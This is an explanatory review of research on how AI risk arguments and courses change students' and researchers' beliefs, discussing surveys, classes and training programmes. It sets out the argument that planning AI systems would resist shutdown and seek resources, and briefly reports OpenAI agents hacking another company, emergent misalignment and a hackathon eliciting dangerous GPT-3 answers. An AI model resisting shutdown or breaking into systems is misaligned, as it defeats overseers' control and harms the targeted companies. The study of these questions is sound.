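# How exposure to AI risk arguments changes students' and researchers' beliefs

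## What the arguments claim and how a change of belief is measured

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who find such arguments convincing teach them in university classes, run courses on them, present them to machine-learning researchers in interviews and write books about them. A smaller body of research measures whether the audience's beliefs change afterwards.

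Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. People half-jokingly call their own estimate of that chance p(doom).

### The two arguments

Most of the studies present the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, or both.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a capable AI system pursue what its designers intend. Developers train a modern system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it until the scores rise, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so some behaviour that the developers don't want will still score well. More capable systems find such behaviour more often, and if people have by then given them control of markets or weapons, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. A similar problem occurs when a call centre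 manager pays staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. Some of them learn to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem, which raises the number of finished calls but leaves customers worse off, even though nobody at the call centre wanted that.

The argument from instrumental incentives (also called instrumental convergence) is that an AI system that can plan would have reason to stay running and gain resources, whatever its goal. It can't reach the goal if someone switches it off, and money, computing power and access to other systems help with nearly any plan. Humans control the off switch and most of the resources, so the system could come into conflict with them without any malice. Similarly, a school-leaver who doesn't know what career she wants still saves money and looks after her health, because both will help in whichever career she picks.

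The arguments depend on each other. If instrumental incentives were weak, the owner of a system with a slightly wrong goal could switch it off and fix it. A system that guarded its own survival would at least be doing so for purposes people had chosen if alignment were easy. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, told IT Brew for *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) that in the long run, any goal that does not put human welfare first will conflict with humans. Recent audiences also have a real incident to consider. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites the case of some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that hacked into another company that summer to solve a problem.

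A listener can doubt several of the premises, including that future systems will pursue goals this single-mindedly and that training will leave a dangerous gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a counterargument to the premise about training, raised at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The counterargument was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing and may therefore be better placed to interpret human values. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, complained more bluntly that people often talk about extinction without giving a mechanism. Which argument a study used therefore matters, because an essay on instrumental incentives will probably do little to persuade a reader who doubts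 that machines will ever be that capable.

### Four things a study can measure

The obvious way to measure belief is to ask for a probability. AI Impacts asks researchers what chance they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and lets them write any number. Kestin and Soares adapted that question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and by offering seven ranges instead of a blank space. Moving one range could therefore mean a change of 5 percentage points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle.

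Even when people give exact probabilities, the size of a change in belief depends on the scale used to measure it. Someone who goes from 1% to 5% and someone who goes from 50% to 54% have both moved 4 percentage points, so a study that averages percentage points treats the two changes as equal. But the first person's odds have grown about fivefold (from 1:99 to 1:19), and the second person's by about a sixth.

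The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and others said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Respondents who hold the last view must either skip a question that asks for a probability or make up a number.

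It is easier to rate agreement with a statement than to estimate a probability. The usual wording comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents mark a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A person can sincerely agree whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, so their answer reveals little about how likely they think it is.

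Researchers can also ask readers how convincing they find a text. In August 2024 AI Impacts published ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, with polls on which ones readers found most compelling. Such polls measure what readers think of the arguments, and a reader can find an argument compelling without believing its conclusion.

A change of belief can also be measured by action, such as applying for a job in AI safety, changing a research topic or giving money. Actions are harder to fake because they take effort or money, but they also depend on opportunity. For example, a retired engineer may be persuaded but have no research topic to change.

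A student might put the risk at 2% before a lecture and 10% after it. She ticks "agree" on the global-priority statement both times, because 2% already seemed enough to worry about. She still thinks the argument is as weak as when she first read it in a magazine, but she raised her estimate because a lecturer she respects takes it seriously. In the summer she does the internship she had already arranged. Her probability has risen fivefold, while the other three measures have not changed.

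### Three designs

A pre-post design asks the same people the same question before and after an intervention, with no comparison group. At the Harvard talk, attendees answered an anonymous poll, listened for about an hour and answered again. When each person's two answers are matched, this design shows how far people moved and in which direction, including any backfire, meaning movement away from the conclusion the argument supports. It cannot show what caused the change. Over a single hour, the most likely explanation other than the arguments is the social setting. Kestin and Soares warn that people who have just heard a talk about the danger may feel social pressure to report a higher risk, which is a form of demand effect. They also warn of self-selection, since people who choose to spend an evening at a talk on AI and extinction may differ from those who stay home.

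If students' beliefs change over a semester, events outside the class could also explain the change. In one week of September 2026, according to the L.A. Times, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. A lecturer who surveyed her class that August and again in December would have measured the combined effect of her teaching and that news.

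A randomised study with a control group deals with the headlines. The researchers in effect toss a coin for each participant, and half of them read the risk argument while the control group reads something else. Both groups live through the same news, so the researchers can subtract:

effect = (change in the group that read the argument) − (change in the control group)

If the readers' average goes from 10% to 18% and the control group's goes from 10% to 15%, the argument accounts for 3 points of the readers' increase and the other 5 came from elsewhere. Even with random assignment, the estimate holds only for people who agreed to take part, and volunteers may be unusual. There may also be demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researchers want, because only one group has read a text with an obvious message. The result also covers only the day of the survey unless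 researchers ask the participants again later.

The easiest way to measure a change of belief is to ask people afterwards whether their view changed. Self-reported change needs no earlier survey, so researchers can include people who took a course years ago, and respondents can say which reading or conversation changed their view. But this method relies on people's memory of an old opinion, which is a known source of error, and it gives little idea of how large the change was. "More worried than before" could describe a rise in someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2% or from 5% to 50%.

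### Where researchers stood

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. Studies of belief change mostly use the 2023 round, which took place in October (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that round's answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts randomly assigned them different wordings of the extinction question. Among the 1,321 who answered the general wording quoted above, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

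Those two figures differ because the answers have a long tail of high values. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the same 1,321 answers with those of chatbots and found that the middle 90% of the researchers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Such a wide spread makes it hard for experiments to detect a change in belief. Suppose two random groups of 50 researchers answer the question once each. The standard error of the difference between their means is 23 × √(2/50), or about 4.6 points, so chance alone will often produce a gap of several points, and a real effect has to reach roughly 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. Asking each person twice helps a great deal, because most of the spread is between people, and comparing each person's two answers removes it. One extreme answer can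 also shift the mean. In a group of 90, one researcher who moves from 5% to 95% raises it by a full point and may leave the median unchanged.

AI Impacts collected researchers' answers for a newer round of the survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business press, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Kestin and Soares compared their audience with the 2023 figures.

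| | October 2023 round | December 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share answering 10% or more | 38% to 51%, depending on wording | 51%, all three wordings pooled |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, 5% and 10% are adjacent round numbers, and the mean rose by only about 2 points. AI Impacts' *FAQ* shows that the median was already 10% on some wordings in the 2023 round. Opinion also remained very divided: Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the new round as 1%, 10% and 25%. The rise doesn't show that any individual changed their mind, because AI Impacts sent the new invitations to people who had published in 2023 and didn't follow the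 earlier respondents. Still, studies have good reason to use a control group, since the baseline can rise in 14 months without any course or leaflet.

The survey's sample may be unrepresentative, and its questions may influence the answers. The response rate in the new round was 10%, and Portfolio reports AI Impacts' own warning that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in the danger, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers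 consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

Dietterich's objection counts against treating 5% or 10% as what the field thinks. It counts less against measurements of change, because a slanted question asked twice slants both answers, and much of the slant cancels. Some may remain, because a question about human extinction may itself be a small risk argument for someone who has never considered the matter.

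Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4.0% named alignment and control and 1.0% human disempowerment, so at most 8.4% gave answers close to the two arguments. Karanam reads this as a correction to the headlines about extinction. It does correct the idea that researchers worry most about extinction, but, as Portfolio also points out, it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts medians, because a person can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes day to day.

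Other recent surveys point to greater concern, again partly because of their wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" there included a financial loss above $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In the newest poll, from October 2026, Cybernews asked only 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very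 plausible.

Researchers' opinion is a starting point for measurement but a poor standard for judging accuracy, so a student who ends a course closer to the researchers' median has not necessarily become more accurate. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years.

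### Where students stood

There is much less baseline data for students. In 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the global-priority statement, and about 40% agreed. Kestin and Soares cite this figure alongside the 70% of US voters who agreed in a July 2023 poll. The student survey covers one university in one year, and because it measured only agreement, it doesn't show what probability the students had in mind. Agreement in a class that starts at 40% can rise or fall a long way, whereas measured agreement can hardly rise in a group where nearly everyone agrees from the start.

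## University classes that taught the case for AI danger

In spring 2011 Geoff Anders, of the organisation Leverage Research, tried to convince two classes of undergraduates that an artificial intelligence was going to kill them all. He spent three sessions on it with each class and gave out a survey before and after. Anders (2011), in *AGI threat persuasion study*, wrote that as far as he knew it was the first study of its kind. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above human level.)

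### Getting students to invent the danger

Anders was teaching students in these classes how to build and assess arguments. He taught that a flawless argument has a true conclusion, however strange, and that if you can't find a flaw after thinking it over, there may not be one. Before the AI sessions, he had said little about the AI arguments except that they were "awesome" or "epic".

Anders then had the students make plans for an AGI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player, rather than lecturing on the danger. Their first plans were about studying the rules and calculating moves. Anders pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power, and an AGI that is switched off won't get better at chess. A backup generator would solve that problem, but humans might not want to install one. Whatever the students suggested, he asked how the AGI would do it. A class that keeps answering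 ends up planning how the AGI could overcome human opposition, and so works out much of the argument from instrumental incentives for itself.

Other parts of the sessions relied less on reasoning. Anders showed a video of Big Dog, a four-legged walking robot, because people tend to find it freaky, and he deliberately didn't comment on that. He played two clips from *Terminator 2*, one of them for the most ominous dialogue he could find. Throughout, he tried to look neutral and hide his own view. He acknowledges in his abstract that he used "a variety of rational and non-rational methods of persuasion".

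After the three sessions, the students expected AGI's impact to be larger and worse than they had before. Both shifts were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but they could still have been small. They are also little evidence that the students became more worried about extinction. A student who decides that AGI will wipe out most office jobs will rate its impact as larger and worse, even if they have never considered that it could kill anyone.

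Anders also had to correct his data. He had published each student's answers, and a reader of the forum LessWrong noticed an error affecting three students in the 8.30 a.m. class. They had missed the first survey, so the table listed their whole final score as their change in score. The correction changed some of the averages in his tables but not his final conclusions, which he had based on students who answered both surveys.

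### Would it have worked for aliens?

Readers of the LessWrong thread, *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, were mostly unsurprised by the result. One of them couldn't think of any threat already on some undergraduates' minds that a competent professor who believed in it, and who required attendance, couldn't make them more worried about. That reader wanted control groups. Between them, the commenters came up with four things that a comparison class could learn instead:

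- nothing in particular about AI
- that AGI won't destroy the world
- that invading aliens will destroy the world
- that the biblical End Times are near

The reader who had asked for control groups liked the class about aliens best. A class arguing against an AGI catastrophe was harder to design because most of those arguments are replies to arguments for one, and it is hard to teach the replies alone.

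The aliens would have been the most informative. Suppose that on a ten-point scale the AI class's rating of the danger from AGI rose by 2 points, and the alien class's rating of the danger from aliens rose by 1.5. Most of the shift would then look like the work of a persuasive teacher with a captive audience, which leaves half a point for anything special about the AI arguments. If the alien class hadn't moved at all, the objection would have been wrong. Anders even had two classes available, so he could have taught one threat to each and asked both classes about both. (Two classes are very few, and a sleepy 8.30 group might differ from the other one for reasons unrelated to aliens.)

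Anders replied in the thread that he doubted he needed a class that learned nothing about AI, because he thought his "before" surveys served the same purpose. He found the idea of teaching an alternative threat interesting. He also said he had meant to test a method of persuasion, not how students would respond to an unbiased presentation of the evidence.

The first part of this reply is weak, because a "before" survey can't rule out outside events. In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and a student could have become more impressed by AI that semester without attending any classes. The last part is better, but it concedes most of the objection. If Anders wanted to know whether his method persuades people, it would be fine for the method to work equally well for aliens. But in that case, the students' shift is very weak evidence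 about the strength of the case for AI danger.

Another commenter suspected, but knew of no studies showing, that having to argue for a position moves people towards it unless it conflicts with something they care deeply about. If so, the chess exercise could have persuaded students because they came up with the ideas themselves, regardless of how good the ideas were. Teaching the same points to another class in an ordinary lecture would have tested this.

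Anders's argument in the paper also has a weak step. It moves from the claim that almost any goal, pursued with enough power, would be catastrophic for humans to the conclusion that there will be a catastrophe if someone builds an AGI. A commenter objected that the same reasoning "proves" that all software crashes, because almost any program picked at random would crash. But programmers write with a purpose and test their work. Others answered that you can't debug a system that tries to take over the world the first time you run it. The objector replied that the first thinking machines would be stupid and people could test them safely. A class on assessing arguments would have been a good place for this reasonable dispute, but according to one critic in the thread, Anders set no homework, gave the students no time outside class to look for counterarguments and brought in no expert who disagreed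 with him.

### Courses that measured learning

A student can learn an argument without accepting it. She may reproduce every step of the chess exercise in an exam and still think the conclusion is false. Other students leave a lecture frightened but can't explain why. To tell these cases apart, a teacher has to ask students both to explain the argument and to give their own estimate of the risk. Later university courses have mostly asked about learning.

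*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan. The course also admitted exchange students, some of them undergraduates. The 35 students who enrolled in 2024 met once a week for three and a half hours and did no programming. The first two weeks covered the basics of machine learning and generative models, and the third covered the alignment problem. Guest speakers later discussed the safety of AI agents and "corrigibility" (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down). For the final project, each team had to identify the risks in its own plan and propose ways to test for and reduce them. Much of the course concerned present-day failures such as false answers, bias and attacks on chatbots, so extinction was at most a small part of it.

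At the end of the course, the university sent out an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire, and 19 of the 35 students answered. In five questions, they rated from 1 to 5 what they had achieved in three areas, how actively they had taken part and how satisfied they were. On reasoning about ethics and safety, 11 of the 19 chose the top rating and 5 the next one down, while 2 said they had achieved nothing. None of the five questions covered how likely or how serious the students thought any risk was. One student wrote of having learned about the risks of generative AI "and alignment, especially agent safety", but this doesn't show whether or how the student's level of worry changed. Tan and colleagues note that the survey may over-represent satisfied students and can't show that the course caused any gains. They plan to add tests before and after the next course.

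Extinction was much more prominent in "Are We Doomed?", a course at the University of Chicago that Rivka Galchen described in The New Yorker. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, taught it with James Evans, a sociologist and computational scientist. Several dozen undergraduates and graduate students met for about three hours every Thursday. Each week a guest expert discussed a different danger: nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, misinformation or AI. The course material included a UN climate report, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and chapters of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

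The guest on AI, in January 2024, was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who had left Google the year before and now warns about the technology. He seemed certain that things would go terribly wrong, and soon. When someone asked him about safeguards, he said, "My advice is to be seventy-six", which was his age. The students laughed, and one of them asked which careers AI would eliminate. Galchen wanted to know how young people take such warnings, and her article gives a reporter's impression of the class. The laughter is hard to interpret as evidence of belief, because people laugh at predictions they find silly and also at ones they fear are true.

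The Chicago course had most of what the LessWrong critics had asked Anders for, since the same two teachers presented five dangers to the same students in the same format. If Holz and Evans had asked students to rate their worry about all five in the first and last weeks, they could have seen whether worry about AI rose more than worry about nuclear war. If worry about all five rose equally, that would suggest that students respond to any well-presented catastrophe. The comparison would be imperfect because most people already know that nuclear weapons are dangerous, so their worry has less room to rise, and because few guest speakers are as memorable as Hinton.

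### Harvard's AI safety course

Boaz Barak, who divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI's alignment team, taught an AI safety course at Harvard in autumn 2025, and its students were asked whether their views had changed. The course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists it as graduate-level, with mathematical maturity and basic machine learning as prerequisites. But in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak, writing as boazbarak (2025), mentions undergraduates as well as graduates, and scientists, engineers and people from law.

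Admission to Harvard's first AI safety course was competitive. The head teaching assistant recalls in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. The staff chose among them by background, interest and their score on a "homework zero", which Barak had set in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. Applicants had to replicate an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Every applicant who did the homework had therefore reproduced evidence for the alignment problem before the first lecture, so even a survey on the first day would have been too late to measure its effect on their beliefs. Many were probably interested in the subject well before that. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first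 week, explained why they had enrolled: one helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group, another had read a book on alignment over the summer, and the third had been impressed by AI's progress in mathematics and programming.

Barak's teaching was far more balanced than Anders's. For the first week, students read an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did. They also read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they are superhuman within five years. In the discussion, someone asked whether a system that only predicts the next word can be said to "want" anything. Another objection was that new technology spreads too slowly for the scenario's timeline to be realistic. Later lectures covered technical training methods, attacks on models, economics and regulation. Barak had worried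 about his conflict of interest, partly because he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily, and he also brought in researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent groups. One student complained afterwards that the course took the industry's safety work "as gospel", and that recording nearly every session for YouTube kept the discussions tame.

In the official evaluation, which Harvard (2025) collected in December, students could say whether the course had changed their views on AI, including how likely it was to end well. Of the 65 students in the class, 13 wrote an answer. Several described what they had learned rather than what they had come to believe. One reported learning without a change of belief, writing "Not really, but I gained the language to talk about it a little better".

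Those who did write about the risk reported different views. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem. Another took some risks of misalignment more seriously, but still expected AI to be a normal technology whose harms would be things like scams and job losses. A third had never believed that AI would soon rise up and kill everyone, and was pleased that Barak thought similarly. In answer to a different question, somebody wrote that they had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". Thirteen volunteers are too few to estimate an average for the class, and none of them gave a probability. But if changes in both directions were common in the whole class, they could cancel out in a survey that reported only the average.

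Students' plans seem to have changed more than their views did. Eighteen of the 32 students who rated the course's effect on their future studies or job chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. A student may change her career plans without changing her estimate of the risk, for example because she found the research interesting or met someone she would like to work for. The teaching staff also sent out their own questionnaire, which 21 students answered, and the head teaching assistant had ChatGPT summarise the replies. According to the summary, an unspecified number of students felt better informed, although their high-level stance "did not radically change".

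### Students who heard the arguments and rejected them

*How my students think about AI* (2026), by dvd, an instructor at a public university in the United States, is the clearest account of students who learned the arguments and rejected them. The instructor taught AI at the end of each of their global politics courses. Students read about AI and its risks, heard lectures and, by the time of the class discussion, had nearly finished a programming project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All of them submitted written work before class, and those who wanted to speak joined the discussion. The account also draws on a day-long workshop for a student organisation.

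These students could discuss the arguments in some detail, and most of them thought the arguments failed. They rejected instrumental incentives because they doubted that an AI system pursues goals at all. They agreed that AI has no desires and does nothing until someone types a prompt, so it can't want to avoid being switched off. They rejected the alignment problem because they expected a capable system to understand what people meant. When the instructor presented the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes the iron from people's blood, the students replied that any system clever enough to do that would understand that nobody had asked for it.

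Many also distrusted the people who make the arguments. They reasoned that AI companies wouldn't build a product they really believed might kill everyone, so the talk of extinction had to be a distraction from lost jobs and environmental damage, or a way for companies to avoid blame for a defective product. When the instructor told a summer class how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, the students responded that the model had simply done the hacking OpenAI told it to do.

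The students were still worried about AI. At least a plurality expected it to have taken the jobs they were hoping for by the time they graduated, and many raised their hands when asked whether they would starve because of it. In *dvd's Shortform*, an earlier and shorter version, dvd wrote that nearly all of the students would gladly pause AI today, but none of them because of catastrophic risk. In an older survey of Japanese students by Ghotbi and Ho (2021), which Tan and colleagues reproduce, 58% named unemployment as their moral concern about AI and 3% named malicious AI.

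The instructor didn't survey the students before teaching began, so nobody can say whether the lectures changed their beliefs, or in which direction. The account also describes only the general mood, so it could easily leave out a few students who changed their minds. A commenter who had taught undergraduates at another state university reported that the arguments for existential risk convinced some students, though many were sceptical.

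The results from these classes conflict less with Anders's than they seem to. Anders reported that his students came to expect a larger and worse impact from AGI. Students who expect AI to take their jobs and perhaps starve them, but think the case for extinction is science fiction, would score high on both questions. Students may still have become harder to persuade since 2011, after three years of using chatbots for homework and hearing from their professors that chatbots are unreliable.

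## Voluntary courses run by AI safety organisations

People apply to the courses that AI safety organisations run and take them in their own time. They usually know what they are applying for, whereas a student may sit through a university lecture on AI danger because she needs the credit. The course organisers hope their students will go on to work on AI safety, so most of the figures they publish are about jobs.

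### Counting careers at BlueDot

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, followed up on the 342 people it accepted, from 450 applications, onto its 2022 course on the alignment problem. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) estimates that 18 of them (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (36%, though BlueDot prints 37%) were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024.

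The two counts rest on different evidence. For the first, staff read the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and career plans. For the second, they searched each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and in January 2024 they sent an alumni survey, whose response rate BlueDot doesn't give. The wider search may explain part of the rise. Still, jobs are fairly easy to check, and the change in method probably didn't produce most of the 105 extra careers.

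The course's contribution to these outcomes is less clear. In 2022 BlueDot didn't reliably know who attended the sessions or did the reading, so some of the 123 may have skipped most of the course. Of the 105, 85 had already written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot claims only that the course got those 85 into useful roles sooner and made them better at the work.

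The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared their old plans with their later actions and survey answers, and judged that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but it counted all 20 in its conclusion. BlueDot doesn't report how many alumni themselves credited the course. Even if all 20 owed their careers to it, they would be 6% of the people accepted, while the headline figure is a 31-point rise.

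Between the two counts, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. People who had applied for an alignment course before then were well placed to join the field even without taking it. The 108 applicants without an offer would have made a useful comparison. If, say, 25% of them had also been working on AI safety by 2024, the course could account for roughly 11 points of the rise, and perhaps less, since BlueDot presumably turned down the weaker candidates.

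Career changes are an even worse measure of beliefs, since people can change jobs without changing their minds. BlueDot's search would also have missed anyone whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 20% but who stayed at a law firm. The 20 people with no plans to enter the field are the most likely to have changed their minds, but people can decide against a career in AI safety and still think AI is dangerous.

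BlueDot was at least unusually open about its method. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's training programmes, including BlueDot's, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She also criticised BlueDot's newer claim that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, because BlueDot doesn't define the term or say how many graduates it counted.

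### ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety asked students more directly about their views. In the summer of 2022 it ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online programme, mostly for undergraduates, meant to take 30 to 40 hours a week. Students first learned machine learning and then spent about two weeks on safety research. They also had weekly readings on the broader arguments, such as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, surveyed its 63 graduates.

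Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, 1 said it had made them think it was less important, and 18 reported neither. Every graduate answered because Woodside made the survey compulsory while keeping it anonymous. Students received the last of their stipend only after confirming, in a second survey with their names on it, that they had completed the first. The stipend came to $4,500 for those who finished the optional final project.

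Every graduate responded, but the response rate excludes the 41 students who dropped out. Their most common reasons were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend the time on other things (12). The second group could easily include someone who had decided the subject didn't matter much. If none of the 41 had changed their view, the share who came to see AI safety as more important would fall from 70% to 42%.

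Students also took the survey only once, at the end, so the change is self-reported and cannot be checked against what they thought in June. After a summer on a paid AI safety programme, they would have known which answer its organisers hoped for, though the survey's anonymity should have reduced that demand effect. Woodside acknowledged that the readings should have included more counterarguments, and said he would add Katja Grace's.

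A student can also call a problem "more important" without thinking that catastrophe is more likely, for example because she has learned how few people work on it. Woodside asked about the probability of an existential catastrophe and tested whether students who put it above 50% differed from the others by gender, year of study or region. He found no significant difference, but with 63 students he could only have detected a large one. Asking the same question in the first week would have taken almost no effort and shown how much each graduate's estimate had changed.

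The programme also made some students less keen to do AI safety research. Woodside didn't mind, since many had enrolled to find out whether the work suited them. BlueDot's method would record no effect on a student who became more worried about AI risk but found that she disliked the work.

Woodside planned another survey for the following spring to find out what the students were doing and how the course had helped them. Those questions are again mostly about careers, so the answers would provide little evidence about whether the 44 still held their new view.

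### Hackathons

Apart Research, an organisation that trains people for AI safety research, ran much shorter weekend hackathons called Alignment Jams. In one, 15 participants spent up to 44 hours testing language models and submitted seven projects. *Results from the language model hackathon* reports "an average increase of 12.5%" in the probability that participants would work in alignment.

The reported 12.5% increase is hard to interpret. It could be relative or in percentage points, so a participant who started at 20% could have ended at 22.5% or 32.5%. The write-up omits how many of the 15 participants answered, and in a group that small, one person could account for much of the rise. The figure also measures what participants intended to do rather than what they believed about the risk, and they were asked on a Sunday evening, after a weekend of free dinners and prizes.

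Any effect the hackathon had on people's beliefs probably came more from seeing how models behave than from arguments. One team wrote 123 prompts to get the worst answers they could from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They rated 115 of the answers as dangerous, while OpenAI's own filter flagged only 22 of the 123. Seeing this gives people new evidence about how well companies control their systems, which may be more persuasive than an essay about instrumental incentives. An advertisement for the next event, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, quotes a participant who "wasn't really into AI safety before the hackathon" and had become more confident of doing good work. Organisers choose flattering testimonials, so this one shows only that newcomers sometimes came.

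Better data on the Alignment Jam hackathons seem to exist. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone involved in the hackathons offered to privately share data on participants' attitudes before and after the first two Jams, with names removed. They also had a survey of 70 people about which AI risk arguments had converted them. Publishing the averages and sample sizes would make the Jams much more useful as evidence.

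The analysis under which that comment appeared draws on a survey of 61 people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course series that BlueDot runs, but reports only their next steps. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and 2 planned to seek funding. The analysis also uses AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers, in which those who had thought more about machines that match human abilities were more likely to put the existential risk at 5% or higher. This could be because exposure to the arguments made people worried, or because researchers who were already worried spent more time thinking about such machines. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

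### What newer courses measure

Courses and their record-keeping have improved since 2022, but published before-and-after data on beliefs remain hard to find for 2025 and 2026. For an earlier round, BlueDot tracked attendance and project submissions instead. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and half submitted a project. He explained that BlueDot used such figures because directly measuring its graduates' effect on the world was very difficult. It would be easy, however, to track beliefs by asking participants for a probability in the first and last weeks.

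Jones's review contains a clue about beliefs. From interviews with participants, conversations with discussion leaders and the finished projects, he concluded that participants learned the technical material very well but did less well on motivation. A common failure was "participants failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks", and some discussion leaders thought the course wasn't clear enough about catastrophe. The weakest part was the second session, "What is AI alignment?", the only one whose readings participants didn't rate above 4 on average. So even people who had applied for a course on alignment could finish it knowing several techniques for making AI safer without seeing why anyone thought the techniques might be needed to prevent a disaster.

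BlueDot Impact claims more than 10,000 alumni, so even a two-question survey could quickly produce a larger data set than any in this field. At its *Context Week* in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, 24 people read about AI risk, planned careers and debated positions that the organisers had assigned them. Some were exploring the field and others already worked in it. Such debates could test whether arguing for a position makes people believe it, as one of Anders's critics suspected, if the organisers assigned the sides at random and asked everyone for a probability before and after. With 12 people on each side the result would be very rough, but the organisers could repeat the exercise in every course.

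University groups could also compare cohorts. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, an eight-week reading group run by students at Harvard, starts again every semester and summer. It covers forecasts of AI progress, how training can go wrong and how well current safety plans work. If the organisers asked every cohort the same questions, they could see whether students who joined in 2026 started out more worried than those who joined in 2024, and whether the course still changed their views.

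### Applicants who were already interested

Of the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars, 90% had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of the work on AI risk. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

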